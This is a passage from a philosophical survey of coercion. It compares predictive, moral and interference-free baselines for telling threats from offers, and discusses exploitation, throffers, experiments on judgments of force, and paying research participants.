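One reply is to accept that the landlord wronged his tenant in November and made her an offer in December. Baldwin takes this view of the boat case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that when someone makes an offer after blocking the recipient's better options, any coercion lies in the blocking. This reply at least identifies the November cuts as the harm. But the landlord attached no condition to those cuts, so they weren't a threat either, and he can collect 40 a night through a plan that contains no threat at any stage.

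Subtraction seems to do better, because removing the landlord's own cuts leaves only the chance that the heating would fail for some other reason. If an old boiler breaks down one night in ten, n is −10, and the demand is a threat however often he has turned the heating off. But this depends on describing his intervention as turning the heating off. He could instead describe it as supplying heat, which his tenant wouldn't have without him, and then n is −100. To choose between these descriptions, we probably need to know what the lease entitles her to. Elhauge would instead ask whether the landlord would have cut the heating if he could not have made any threat.

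Another reply is to keep the forecast but make it from a date before the harmful practice began. In October, we would have predicted a warm flat on 1 December, so the demand is a threat. The dictator's bargains also become threats if we forecast from a date before he abolished the liberties.

It is hard to know how far back the forecast should start. If the landlord installed the heating only last year, the forecast before then would have been a cold flat, so his demand counts as an offer. Someone born into slavery has no earlier period of freedom to use as a baseline. And if the landlord sells the building in December, the tenant may already expect to be cold, even though the new owner did nothing to cause it.

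Two cases that an editor put to Zimmerman show what may guide the choice of date. In the first, Q scrimps to buy a car that he needs to earn a living and drives it for years. P steals it and proposes to return it if Q does a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, Q stole the car from P, who finds it many years later, takes it back and makes the same proposal. Say the car is worth 100 to Q and the task costs him 30, so a = 70 and b = 0. If we measure from just before the proposal, Q has no car in either case, so n = 0 and both proposals are offers. If we measure from just before P took the car, n = 100 and both are threats.

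Many people will want to call only the first a threat. We can get that result by setting the baseline before Q's theft in the second case, but then we need a reason not to set it before Q's purchase in the first. The obvious reason is that Q had a right to the car he bought. Zimmerman, who wants to keep rights out of the definition of coercion, says he isn't sure that the two proposals differ, and that we may have to give up some intuitions to keep a good theory.

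The phrase "before the harmful practice began" has a similar problem, because we need a baseline to call a practice harmful. The butcher's customers could call his higher prices a harmful practice and set the baseline before the increase, but he could reply that he had been undercharging them for years.

Some writers have given up on finding a predictive baseline that avoids these problems. In *An Austro-Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, Wysocki (2021) revisits his earlier attempt to separate threats from offers in purely descriptive terms and comes to doubt that anyone will find the right baseline. In *Coercion, voluntary exchange, and the Austrian School of Economics*, Megger and Wysocki (2022) define threats by the proposer's intentions instead.

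## Moral baselines and the case against them

A moral baseline avoids the problem of the date. If the lease entitles the tenant to heating, the landlord owes her a warm flat on 1 December however often he turned the heating off in November, so n = 0 and his demand is a threat. Someone born into slavery has a right to freedom even though he has never had it. A man is entitled to get his car back for nothing if he bought it but not if he stole it, which gives the result many people want in both of Zimmerman's car cases. But with a moral baseline, we have to know what people are owed before we can say who is threatening whom.

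### Wertheimer's two-part theory

Alan Wertheimer developed the most prominent theory of this kind in his 1987 book *Coercion*. He worked largely from American court decisions on matters such as contracts, plea bargains, and consent to searches and medical procedures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theory asks two questions:

- Would refusing leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be? If so, the proposal is a threat. Wertheimer thinks this often comes down to whether the proposer says he will violate her rights.
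- Does she have any reasonable choice except to give in? If not, the threat coerces her.

The second question is needed because a threat can be wrongful but trivial. Answering it takes another moral judgment, which Kiener describes as whether the victim is morally entitled to give in. That depends on what the proposer demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

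An employer tells an employee, "Sleep with me or I will fire you." An employee who does her work and refuses to sleep with her employer ought to keep her job, so refusing would leave her below the moral baseline, and the proposal is a threat. Whether it coerces her depends on her alternatives. If a better firm has already offered her a job, her employer has threatened her but perhaps not coerced her.

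The second proposal is "do your job or I will fire you". Nobody owes a job to an employee who won't work, so refusing leaves her no worse off than she ought to be. This makes the proposal an offer, and the second question doesn't arise, even if losing the job would ruin her.

The employee would lose the same job in both cases, but what she is owed depends on what she has refused to do. So we have to work out the moral baseline for someone who has refused this particular demand, rather than set it once for each employee.

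That is awkward where employers may dismiss people without giving a reason. An employee there has no general right to keep her job, so her employer would have to violate some narrower right, presumably a right not to be fired for refusing sex. But the natural defence of that right is that nobody should use a job to extract sex, which already implies that the proposal is wrong. We would then be using our verdict on the proposal to set the baseline that was supposed to give us that verdict.

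### Threatening to do wrong

The philosopher Vinit Haksar (1976) and later the legal theorist Mitchell Berman focused on the proposer's act instead of the recipient's position. On their view, a coercive threat is wrong because carrying it out would be wrong. Berman holds in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002) that nonmoral facts alone can't settle whether a proposal is coercive.

This usually gives the same results as Wertheimer's first question, because leaving people with less than they are owed is normally wrong. The results can differ when the harm would fall on someone else. Suppose a bank robber tells a cashier that he will shoot a customer unless she opens the safe. The cashier might still end up with everything she is owed, but shooting the customer would be wrong, and that is enough for Haksar and Berman. (Wertheimer could reply that she is also owed a working day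 in which nobody shoots her customers.)

In *On the moral objection to coercion*, the philosopher Stephen White gives two pairs of cases in which whether a threat is permissible seems to depend entirely on the morality of the threatened act. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee unless he hands in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. A private investigator may refuse to look into a jewel theft unless the victim pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, because investigating is already her duty.

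There seem to be exceptions in both directions to the principle that a threat is wrong exactly when the threatened act is wrong. White considers a man who threatens to destroy the only copy of his own book manuscript unless an acquaintance goes out with him. He is free to destroy it, but he shouldn't make the threat. Blackmail seems to be another such exception. In the other direction, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nuclear deterrence, where some people think a government may threaten a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. White keeps only a moral presumption against threatening to do what it would be wrong to do, and allows that other threats may be wrong for other reasons.

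Even the weaker principle needs an explanation, since threatening to beat a man up doesn't injure him. White imagines Green telling Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Green already has a duty not to assault Brown. By threatening him, she leaves it up to Brown to make sure she does her duty, and he shouldn't have to bear that responsibility.

### The two pharmacists

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, gives two cases that seem to call for a moral baseline. In both, someone urgently needs medicine. In the first, a private pharmacist will sell it to her for $50, a fair price. In the second, a corrupt pharmacist who receives public money to dispense it for free demands a $50 kickback.

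If going without the medicine is as bad as losing 5,000, then a = −50 and b = −5,000 in both cases. The private pharmacist doesn't owe the customer free medicine, so the moral baseline is −5,000 and the sale is an offer. The corrupt pharmacist does owe her free medicine, so the baseline is 0 and the demand is a threat. This fits the common view that only the corrupt pharmacist's customer could justifiably demand her money back on the ground that he coerced her.

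A predictive baseline might give the same results, because public pharmacists normally hand over the medicine. Garnett accepts that a careful search should find some nonmoral difference between the cases, but thinks this difference matters only because of the moral difference that comes with it. We can test this by supposing that every public pharmacist in town has demanded kickbacks for years. The patient would expect to go without the medicine unless she paid, so the predictive baseline drops to −5,000 and the demand for a kickback counts as an offer. It still seems to be a threat, as the moral baseline implies.

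The rights that matter here are the ones people have after we have weighed everything relevant. If a landowner won't let you climb into his walled garden until you sign a contract, he restricts your movement, which normally needs some justification. But you have no right to be in his garden, so the contract isn't invalid. The trouble is that this standard also excludes some cases that many people do regard as coercive. Garnett gives three:

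- A tells B, who is deeply in love with A and can't imagine a worthwhile life without A, that their relationship will end unless B cuts ties with a religious community.
- A pays B, who is extremely poor, $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price.
- The government threatens drunk drivers with a fair penalty, and B stops driving drunk to avoid it.

B has no right to A's love, to A's money or to drive drunk without penalty, so by this standard nobody is coercing B. Wertheimer and Berman could answer that any coercion here isn't the kind that matters morally, because it doesn't show that A acted wrongly, that B is less to blame or that B's consent is invalid.

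Garnett thinks this overlooks another way coercion matters. Having to submit to someone else's will can make a person's life go worse even when nobody has violated her rights. So he separates coercion as a wrong, which he thinks depends on rights, from coercion as something bad for the victim, which he thinks doesn't. He borrows a comparison with autonomy from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If we force a child to eat her broccoli, she loses the good of deciding for herself, though we may be justified. If we force an adult, she loses the same good, and we also violate her right to decide.

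### Circularity

The circularity objection applies when a theory defines freedom by rights and then defends those rights by appeal to freedom. Suppose a landowner fences off a lake. When villagers ask why he may keep them out, he says that using his land without permission would violate his freedom. They reply that his guards violate theirs by dragging them out of the water. If freedom means not having one's rights violated, he can answer that they lose no freedom, because they have no right to swim there. But this assumes the point in dispute, whether they have that right. If we assumed instead that they may swim there, the same definition would make the landowner the coercer.

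*Are markets coercive?* (2026) criticises defenders of free markets who hold that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition. The author's summary, also titled *Are Markets Coercive?*, objects that this definition strips the idea of coercion of evaluative force. If someone defines coercion as a violation of rights and then says that markets don't coerce, he has told us only that markets respect the rights he already believed in. Zimmerman's *Taking liberties* (2002) similarly objects that building morality into the definition of liberty makes liberty a merely derivative feature of institutions.

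A theorist can avoid the circle by defending property rights on other grounds, such as people's interests or what they have agreed to. She can then use those rights to define coercion without assuming what she set out to prove, but she can't also use coercion as a basic concept to justify them. Garnett thinks the worry about this limitation has some merit.

Theories that start from the victim's will may have a similar problem. White points out that if our main reason for calling Brown's choice unfree is that Green coerced him, then saying that she made him unfree doesn't explain what was wrong with coercing him.

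### Redundancy

If coercing someone just means getting her to act by threatening to violate her rights, it isn't clear what the word "coercion" adds. Critics also object that moralised theories reverse the order of explanation. We usually think a robber acts wrongly because he coerces his victim, but on these theories he coerces her because what he threatens is wrong.

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that the law can do without the idea of coercion, because courts have no reasonably definite understanding of it and it distracts them from what matters. In American federal courts, for example, a defendant who pleads coercion may have to show that he faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable opportunity to avoid it. On Wright's reading, this test doesn't compare the threatened harm with the crime, so a man who transports some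 marijuana because a gang will otherwise destroy his home would seem to have no defence, although his crime is small and his loss would be large. Yet courts have accepted threats of substantial property damage as grounds for a shorter sentence, and Wright finds no obvious reason for the difference.

Wright also uses the word "baseline", but for the amount of resistance we expect from people. Someone who murders innocent people because of a threat to break his phone has fallen below it. This baseline concerns Wertheimer's second question, whether the victim had a reasonable choice, and doesn't help us tell threats from offers.

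Berman answers the charge of redundancy by saying that we make claims about coercion for particular moral purposes, such as excusing the victim or setting aside her consent. White's account helps answer the complaint about backwards explanation. Beating Brown up and making him responsible for preventing the beating are different wrongs, so the first can help explain the second.

The redundancy objection applies more to the word than to the baseline. If courts took Wright's advice, they would still have to know whether the patient was entitled to free medicine before ordering the pharmacist to repay her $50.

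### The police officer's threat

Suppose a police officer tells a man who is aiming a gun at a bystander, "Drop the gun or I will shoot." If the officer is justified in shooting, the man isn't entitled to keep aiming and stay unhurt. Refusing leaves him no worse off than he ought to be, so the moral baseline implausibly classifies the officer's statement as an offer.

The legal philosopher William Edmundson extends the argument to the state. If a government may justly punish criminals, the punishment it threatens wouldn't leave them worse off than they ought to be. So on a moralised theory, enforcing just laws isn't coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a mafia that will destroy people's property if they don't pay for protection with a just state that will confiscate it if they don't pay taxes. Both use much the same technique, but arguably only the mafia coerces people.

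Edmundson accepts this conclusion, and thinks that law enforcement of this kind needs no special scrutiny. Wertheimer and Haksar instead allow that coercion can be justified. Shooting people or locking them up normally wrongs them, even if the officer has a good enough reason this time. We could therefore set the baseline by what people are normally owed, which makes n = 0 and turns the officer's proposal back into a threat. Edmundson replies that a moralised theory gives us no reason to do this. Setting the baseline this way would also make the owner of the walled garden a coercer, at least until we had heard his justification, because stopping people from going where they like normally needs to be justified too.

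Garnett's distinction offers a better solution. The gunman can't complain that the officer wronged him, but he did have to submit to the officer's will, which may be somewhat bad for him. So we can say that the officer coerced him without doing anything wrong. But then some of what people ordinarily call threats won't be threats on the moral baseline, and we need another test to identify them.

Another objection concerns what we need to know to recognize a threat. If you see a stranger point a gun at someone and order him to lie down, you can tell that it is a threat without knowing whether the stranger is a robber or a plainclothes officer. If threats were defined by a moral baseline, you would have to find out which he was before you could tell.

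### Whose morality sets the baseline

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what someone is owed. Suppose a man with a suitable kidney asks a dying patient to pay $20,000 for it. If she is owed the kidney, her baseline is survival and he is threatening her; otherwise, her baseline is death and he is making an offer.

Hardly anyone thinks a patient is owed someone else's kidney, but some arguments seem to imply that she is. One, associated with Hale, holds that property is coercive because the state enforces owners' power to exclude others. *Are Markets Coercive?* points out that the state also enforces people's control over their own bodies. By the same reasoning, anyone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. The essay treats this as an apparent reductio of the argument and concludes that both this view and the libertarian one fail.

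Since Wertheimer draws on court decisions, he could reply that the law often settles who owes what. The tenant, for example, can point to her lease. But if the law allows owners to beat slaves, a baseline set by legal rights would make the owner's proposal to Nozick's slave an offer. To call it a threat, we have to judge the law by a moral standard, and people may disagree about that too.

Another reply is that a theory of threats ought to reflect this disagreement. People who argue over Nozick's drowning man may be arguing about the duty to rescue, and a moral baseline explains why that duty matters. This seems right, but a moral baseline won't help two parties agree on whether a demand is a threat if they share neither a morality nor a court.

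### Accounts without a baseline

Some philosophers have tried to avoid these disputes by defining coercion without a baseline. In 1986, Joel Feinberg proposed measuring the pressure on the victim's will. On his account, the coercer threatens to cause, or fail to prevent, something the victim doesn't want, and gives her some evidence that he means it. He also takes control of her options, so that she can't both refuse the demand and escape the consequence. Feinberg then estimates the total burden on her from how unwelcome she finds the demand and the threatened consequence.

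Because the pressure depends on the victim's own feelings, a threat to pat someone on the back can coerce him if he is terrified of being patted. Very tempting offers can also coerce, such as a millionaire's offer to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Frankfurt required even more pressure, though few philosophers have followed him. On his view, the victim's desire to avoid the penalty must be so strong that it moves her whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable.

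Pressure alone doesn't distinguish the robber from the drug company, since paying is 4,900 better than refusing in both cases. Feinberg's condition about controlling options might distinguish them, because the robber took away the passer-by's option of keeping both her money and her health, while the company didn't make the patient ill. But the robber took this option away only if the passer-by would otherwise have had it, so Feinberg's condition also relies on a baseline.

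Grant Lamond looks at the coercer's intentions. He thinks the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something because the other person doesn't want it done. This distinguishes the two drummers, as does Nozick's condition about the proposer's reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. A bluffer can coerce people without intending any harm. And deliberately disadvantaging someone doesn't always need a justification, as when a host seats a social rival between two bores at dinner. A disadvantage is also hard to identify without some comparison. Nozick's drug supplier refuses to sell because he knows how much the addict wants the drug. This sets the addict back if we compare it with his usual purchase, but only fails to help him if we compare it with having no supplier.

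In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson argues that we need baselines only because we focus on the victim. Nozick's conditions require very little of the coercer, so a child with a water pistol might meet them as well as a man with a gun. Anderson thinks we should ask what gives the gunman his power. The gunman has to get a weapon, carry it, make people aware of it and be ready for the obvious countermeasures. Even a robber with an imitation gun relies on what other people have done with real ones.

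Anderson later identified coercion with the ability to enforce one's decisions about what other people do, typically through force, violence or threats of them. On this view, we can say that the police officer and the robber both coerce without deciding who is in the right. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that coercion is objectionable because it creates inequalities of power, and with them relationships in which one person is subordinate to another.

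Anderson's account probably handles the officer case better than any moral baseline does. But it identifies who is in a position to coerce, and doesn't classify every proposal as a threat or an offer. The scheming drummer can't enforce anything and can only make the evening unpleasant, but we still want to know whether his demand for 50 is a threat.

### Experiments on judgments of force

Both sides in this debate appeal to what people would ordinarily call coercion. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) tested whether moral judgments affect the closely related judgment that someone was forced to act. They recruited visitors to a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, and gave each person one version of a short story.

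In the first study, a captain's ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife overboard. In the second study, a hospital's chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require the doctor to obey. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and knows that the drug will cure her, and in the other he likes her and knows that it will kill her. The third study used the same hospital story but asked whether the doctor really had the option not to prescribe the drug. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

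| Statement | Participants | Mean, neutral or good act | Mean, bad act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced to throw the cargo (or his wife) overboard | 52 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 56 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing it | 60 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Phillips and Knobe suggest that people first make a rough moral judgment, which affects whether they think the person had any other option. If they think he did, they are less inclined to say that he was forced. The storm is just as dangerous in both versions of the captain's story, but people seem to treat drowning with his wife, and not drowning with the cargo, as an option.

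Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, replicated the effect online with 120 people, 11 of whom they excluded. In their story, the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. Participants rated the sailor as less forced when he threw passengers than when he threw cargo (p = 0.037). Other participants, who were asked whether the captain forced the sailor, gave slightly higher ratings in the passenger version, but the difference was not significant. In that version, people agreed more strongly that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced (p = 0.032), even though the first claim implies the second. There was no such gap in the cargo version.

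This inconsistency makes it risky to use the results as evidence for a moralised theory. Young and Phillips suggest that people focus on whichever person they are blaming and adjust their judgments of force to fit. In another of their experiments, directing attention to the captain or to the sailor changed the ratings. If they are right, morality may distort people's judgments of force without being part of what "forced" means. Moral judgments also influence whether people think someone acted intentionally, caused an outcome, or did something rather than allowed it, according to *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*.

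These studies also bear more on Wertheimer's second question than on his first. They varied how bad it was to comply, and he would agree that a captain has less excuse for drowning his wife than for losing the ship's cargo. To test the moral baseline, researchers would have to keep the demand the same and vary whether the person under pressure is entitled to something better, which these studies didn't do. Garnett makes this kind of comparison with his two pharmacists.

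## Coercive offers, throffers and exploitation

Most philosophers who use a baseline think that only threats coerce. Zimmerman and Stevens disagree, and both call the proposal to Nozick's slave a coercive offer. If they are right, we can use a baseline to classify a proposal as a threat or an offer without learning whether it is coercive.

### The island employer

Zimmerman imagines an employer who kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island beach. The jobs at the employer's factory there are much worse than those on the mainland. The next day, the employer proposes to keep the man from starving if he takes a job at the factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version without the kidnapping, in which a destitute man is already on the island and the employer pays him a pittance while preventing boats from being built.

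Suppose a mainland job is worth 100 to the man, the factory job 10, and starving −5,000. He was starving just before the proposal, so n = −5,000. Accepting gives a = 10 and refusing gives b = −5,000, so the proposal is an offer.

Zimmerman then adds a second baseline, the position the man would be in if the employer had not interfered with him. He would have a mainland job, so this baseline is 100, and accepting the offer still leaves him well below it. Zimmerman calls this a coercive offer. Given where he is, the man is glad to receive it, but he would much rather have the mainland job that the employer's interference prevents him from having.

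Almost everyone would prefer some other situation to their own, so Zimmerman adds two conditions. The preferred situation must be feasible, and the proposer must actively prevent the recipient from being in it. The proposer's costs count against feasibility only when he is merely declining to help, so the slave owner can't argue that freeing the slave is infeasible because it would cost too much.

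Suppose another factory owner reaches the beach first and proposes the same job on the same terms. She didn't bring the man to the island and isn't keeping him there. Without her he would still be starving, so the interference-free baseline is −5,000. Zimmerman says she exploits the man but doesn't coerce him.

The interference can come long before the proposal. In another of Zimmerman's cases, someone secretly removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat and, when the boat capsizes, proposes to rescue the non-swimmer in return for his life savings. Frankfurt's test removes only the proposed intervention, here the rescue. Zimmerman's second baseline also restores the life jacket.

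### What counts as preventing

Zimmerman admits it can be hard to say what counts as prevention. If a trader quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges an infected customer an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to say the trader coerces her. If an accident destroys everyone else's penicillin and the one remaining seller charges the same price, he thinks the seller only exploits her.

Intentions may matter too. One prosecutor charges a man with trafficking heroin because she has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering him a lesser charge in return for evidence against his accomplices. Another has a weak case and brings the trafficking charge to scare the man into pleading guilty to a lesser one. Both put the man in a position he would rather not be in. But Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, because she brought the charge to make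 the man vulnerable to it.

A more serious problem is that ordinary sellers also prevent people from getting what they want. Suppose a drug company locks its warehouse to stop a patient from walking in and taking medicine for free, which is feasible and which she would strongly prefer to buying it. Zimmerman's conditions seem to make the company's offer to sell her the medicine coercive. The natural reply is that the company has a right to lock up its own stock, but Zimmerman wanted to define coercion without appealing to rights.

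Zimmerman developed his theory to settle whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and poverty. He concludes that most wage proposals are offers, and that they are coercive only if employers prevent workers from having some feasible and much better alternative. He leaves open whether employers do this. For example, when a conglomerate decided to close a steelworks in Youngstown, Ohio, a group of workers and local supporters tried to buy it but couldn't raise the capital. Zimmerman doesn't decide whether the people who controlled the capital prevented an alternative or merely failed to support one.

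The result also depends on how much we remove. In a perfectly competitive labour market, every employer pays the same wage for the same work. If we remove one employer's offer, the worker can get the same job elsewhere, so that offer makes no difference to her. To find coercion, we have to remove the whole practice of offering the market wage and predict what the economy would be like without it. Nozick preferred to remove single acts when classifying threats of punishment, since nobody knows what the world would be like if no one punished crimes. Zimmerman replies that our ignorance is no reason to avoid the larger comparison when we can make it.

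### Does the offer coerce, or the blocking?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any coercion lies in the blocking, and suggests that the dispute with Zimmerman may be mostly verbal. The kidnapping is certainly coercion by force, whether or not a job offer follows.

The two views need not disagree about whether the man's contract binds him. Zimmerman thinks a drowning man's promise to hand over his life savings is probably void even if the rescuer just happened to be passing. So a court could set the contract aside because it is exploitative, without deciding whether the offer coerced anyone.

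The encyclopedia's view has one odd result. If the employer stranded the man to get a worker, then on this view he coerced the man into being on the island but not into working in the factory.

Stevens goes further than Zimmerman and argues that threats are coercive if and only if offers are. Coercion requires justification, so if only threats could coerce, there would be a moral difference between a threat and an otherwise identical offer. Stevens thinks there is none. His evidence is a case in which a highwayman demands money only once the traveller already expects to die. The highwayman could plead that he was only making an offer, which gave her two options where she had one, but this is obviously no defence.

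The example is weaker than it seems, because the highwayman is also the reason the traveller expected to die. If a different man had the gun and a passer-by proposed to disarm him in return for the traveller's money, she would face the same payoffs. The passer-by might be behaving badly, but he wouldn't be doing what the highwayman did. The highwayman example therefore supports Zimmerman's claim about people who create the baseline better than it supports a claim about offers in general.

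### The millionaire and bargaining power

In Feinberg's example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. He didn't make the child ill or the mother poor, or interfere with them in any other way, and presumably he doesn't owe her the money. If she refuses, she is no worse off than she would have been without him, so his proposal is an offer on a predictive baseline, a moral baseline and Zimmerman's interference-free baseline.

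Feinberg still thinks the millionaire's offer coerces the woman, because it leaves her with "no choice" but to comply or suffer something unacceptable. Kiener notes that, unlike Zimmerman, Feinberg doesn't require the millionaire to have controlled her situation in any way.

How we measure pressure therefore matters. Suppose the child's death is as bad for her as losing 5,000 and the sex is as bad as losing 1,000. Complying is then 4,000 better than refusing. If the millionaire asked only for a thank-you letter, and writing it were as bad as losing 1, complying would be 4,999 better. By this measure, the harmless request is more coercive. If we instead add up how unwelcome the demand and the alternative are, which is closer to Feinberg's idea of a total burden, the total is 6,000 for the sex and 5,001 for the letter. This puts the two proposals in the right order, but the letter still gets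 a very high score, and so would a surgeon's normal fee for saving the child.

Joan McGregor, another philosopher, objects that comparing "better off" with "worse off" ignores power. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, at least two conditions must hold before one party has enough bargaining power to coerce another:

- The weaker party depends on the stronger, for example because there is nobody else to deal with.
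- The stronger party can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, such as losing her life, health or security.

If the stronger party then takes advantage of this position, she counts it as coercion and not just exploitation, no matter how the inequality arose. So the millionaire coerces the mother, and the factory owner who merely found the man on the beach probably coerces him too.

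McGregor's account explains why these cases seem so similar to the person receiving the proposal. But the only doctor for miles around meets both conditions with every seriously ill patient. Whether she coerces them depends on whether she takes advantage of her position, which is hard to judge without some idea of what she should charge.

### Exploitation and the fair price

Those who think only threats coerce can still condemn the millionaire and the factory owner for exploitation. On Wertheimer's widely accepted analysis, A exploits B by taking advantage of B's vulnerability to gain an unfair share of the benefits. Both may still gain from the deal.

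Judging whether a share is unfair requires another baseline. We look for a threat by comparing the outcome of refusing with what the recipient would otherwise have, and for exploitation by comparing the terms of the deal with fair terms. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, mention the outcome of an idealised market as one possible standard of fairness.

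In one version of Nozick's drowning man case, the rescue would cost the boat owner 50 in time and fuel, and the man would pay up to 100,000 to be saved. At any price between these, both are better off than without a deal. If several boats were competing for his business, the price would fall to about 50. A demand for 60,000 is an offer on the predictive baseline, since he would otherwise drown, but it is about 59,950 above the competitive price.

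Lyons looked at how the parties divide the gain. He thought one party had used superior bargaining power to force a hard bargain if that party got far more than the minimum it would have accepted, while the other got hardly more than its own minimum. The boat owner meets this description if he charges 99,000, but he may not if he charges 60,000, since the drowning man then keeps 40,000 of the gain. Zimmerman objects that the test leaves "far more" undefined, and that the minimum people would accept can change with their circumstances.

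A competitive price has a similar problem, because it depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose an accident destroys most of the world's penicillin and leaves only one seller. The seller's high price looks exploitative compared with the price before the accident, but perhaps not compared with the price in an imaginary market with the same shortage, where even competing sellers could charge a great deal. Likewise, when many people are out of work, competition among them can push the market wage down to almost nothing. A mill owner who pays that wage doesn't exploit anyone by the competitive standard, which many people would take as a reason to reject it.

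A competitive price also doesn't explain much about the millionaire. His proposal seems wrong because he asks for sex at all, not because he asks for more of it than a rival millionaire would.

### Throffers and unwelcome offers

Stevens argues that Steiner's inequalities misclassify threats, offers and throffers (mixtures of the two) alike. He gives a counterexample for each:

- The offer of beans for a cow, which the owner would rather refuse, fits none of the inequalities.
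- Someone demands a woman's money and says he will otherwise give her the rough edge of his tongue. This is a threat, but a weak one, and again she would rather refuse.
- Someone says he will kill her unless she accepts the beans for her cow. Stevens regards this as a throffer, but both choices leave her below the baseline, so Steiner's inequalities make it a threat.

Stevens thinks the problem is that n is a single number. His own test, which classed most of the landlord's demands as throffers, replaces n with *c* and *d*, the values of doing and not doing what the proposer wants if there had been no proposal. An offer improves one choice and a threat worsens one, and both leave the other choice unchanged. A throffer improves one choice and worsens the other.

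In the table, the cow is worth 1,000 to its owner, the beans 5, the money 100 and the scolding −10. Death is again as bad as losing 5,000. In the last row, someone proposes to pay a woman 10 to go for a run that is worth 20 to her and that she was going to take anyway.

| Proposal | a | b | c | d | Steiner | Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans for the cow | −995 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | unclassified | offer |
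| Money or a scolding | −100 | −10 | −100 | 0 | unclassified | threat |
| Beans for the cow, or death | −995 | −5,000 | −1,000 | 0 | threat | throffer |
| Ten dollars or death | 10 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 | throffer | throffer |
| Ten for a run she would take anyway | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | throffer | offer |

The runner is also a counterexample to the looser rule that a proposal is a threat whenever b is below n. Without the proposal she would have gone running, so n = 20. If she refuses, she stays at home, so b = 0, and the rule absurdly classifies the payment as a threat. Stevens avoids this by comparing b with d, the outcome of staying at home when there is no proposal. The correction matters only when the recipient would have complied anyway. In the other four rows the recipient would not have, so n and d are the same.

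Stevens concludes that throffers are a third kind of proposal, distinct from both threats and offers. He argues that an offer makes some choice more attractive than it would have been, which a threat never does, so nothing can be both. Throffers count as threats under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test.

We can also use Stevens's four quantities to separate a throffer into its parts. The recipient's reason to comply is a − b, which equals (c − d) + (a − c) + (d − b). The first term is how much she would have preferred complying to not complying if there had been no proposal, the second is the reward, and the third is the penalty. For "ten dollars or death", these are 0, 10 and 5,000, so the penalty provides almost all of her reason to comply. For the beans and death, they are −1,000, 5 and 5,000. If someone instead promised a large fortune for complying and a mild scolding for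 refusing, almost all of her reason would come from the reward.

Asking whether the penalty alone would have coerced the victim seems more useful than arguing over what to call the proposal. A robber who also gives each victim a small reward has technically made a throffer, but that shouldn't help him in court.

### Paying people to take part in research

Researchers often pay people to take part in studies, so research ethics committees have to decide whether offers can coerce. Millum and Garnett describe a company that wants to test a blood pressure drug in a country where most people live on less than a dollar a day, and proposes to pay each participant about $100. The chair of the local committee considers this payment coercive, so the committee will approve the study only if the company pays much less.

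In a 2012 survey that Millum and Garnett cite, 65% of committee members, researchers and others involved in research studies agreed that payment is coercion if it gets people to take part who otherwise would not. 82% agreed that it is coercion when participants feel they have no reasonable alternative. By the first standard, nearly every job involves coercion.

Most philosophers who have written on the question disagree. The company doesn't owe anyone $100, so people who refuse are no worse off than they would have been without the offer, or than they ought to be. *Good reasons to vaccinate* (2020) argues that adding a payment to the existing options cannot coerce. It contrasts this with Australia's "No Jab, No Pay" scheme, which arguably coerces because it removes the option of staying unvaccinated and still getting the pay, an option people are entitled to.

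Millum and Garnett think the two sides mean different things by "coercion". They apply Garnett's distinction between coercion as a wrong, which can invalidate consent, and coercion as something bad for the victim, which doesn't. They call the second kind coercion as subjection. It occurs when three conditions hold:

- The participant enrols because it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptably bad.
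- The researchers have got her to enrol by helping to make this true.
- The researchers' reasons for wanting her to enrol are not all reasons that also move her.

The second condition is much weaker than Zimmerman's prevention condition. The researchers meet it just by making the offer, because enrolling was not a way out of poverty before then.

The $100 study probably meets all three conditions. A study that pays American students $5,000 to catch influenza usually doesn't, because most students have acceptable alternatives. An early trial of a drug for a fatal disease doesn't either, if the patients enrol largely to help future patients, a goal the researchers share. But a study that gives HIV patients treatment they can't get elsewhere, in return for data that don't interest them, does subject them to the researchers' will. Millum and Garnett still think this study is obviously permissible,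 because the patients gain so much.

Millum and Garnett also argue that reducing the payment doesn't make it less coercive. Subjection depends on how bad it is to refuse, not on how good it is to accept. Someone desperate enough to do degrading work for a dollar a day is no freer than someone who would do it only for more than $100. The committee's cut would leave participants just as coerced and with less money, so researchers should consider paying more. The argument doesn't cover payments too small to relieve anyone's poverty, since these can't be the only way out of it. Millum and Garnett accept that token payments such as cinema tickets don't coerce.

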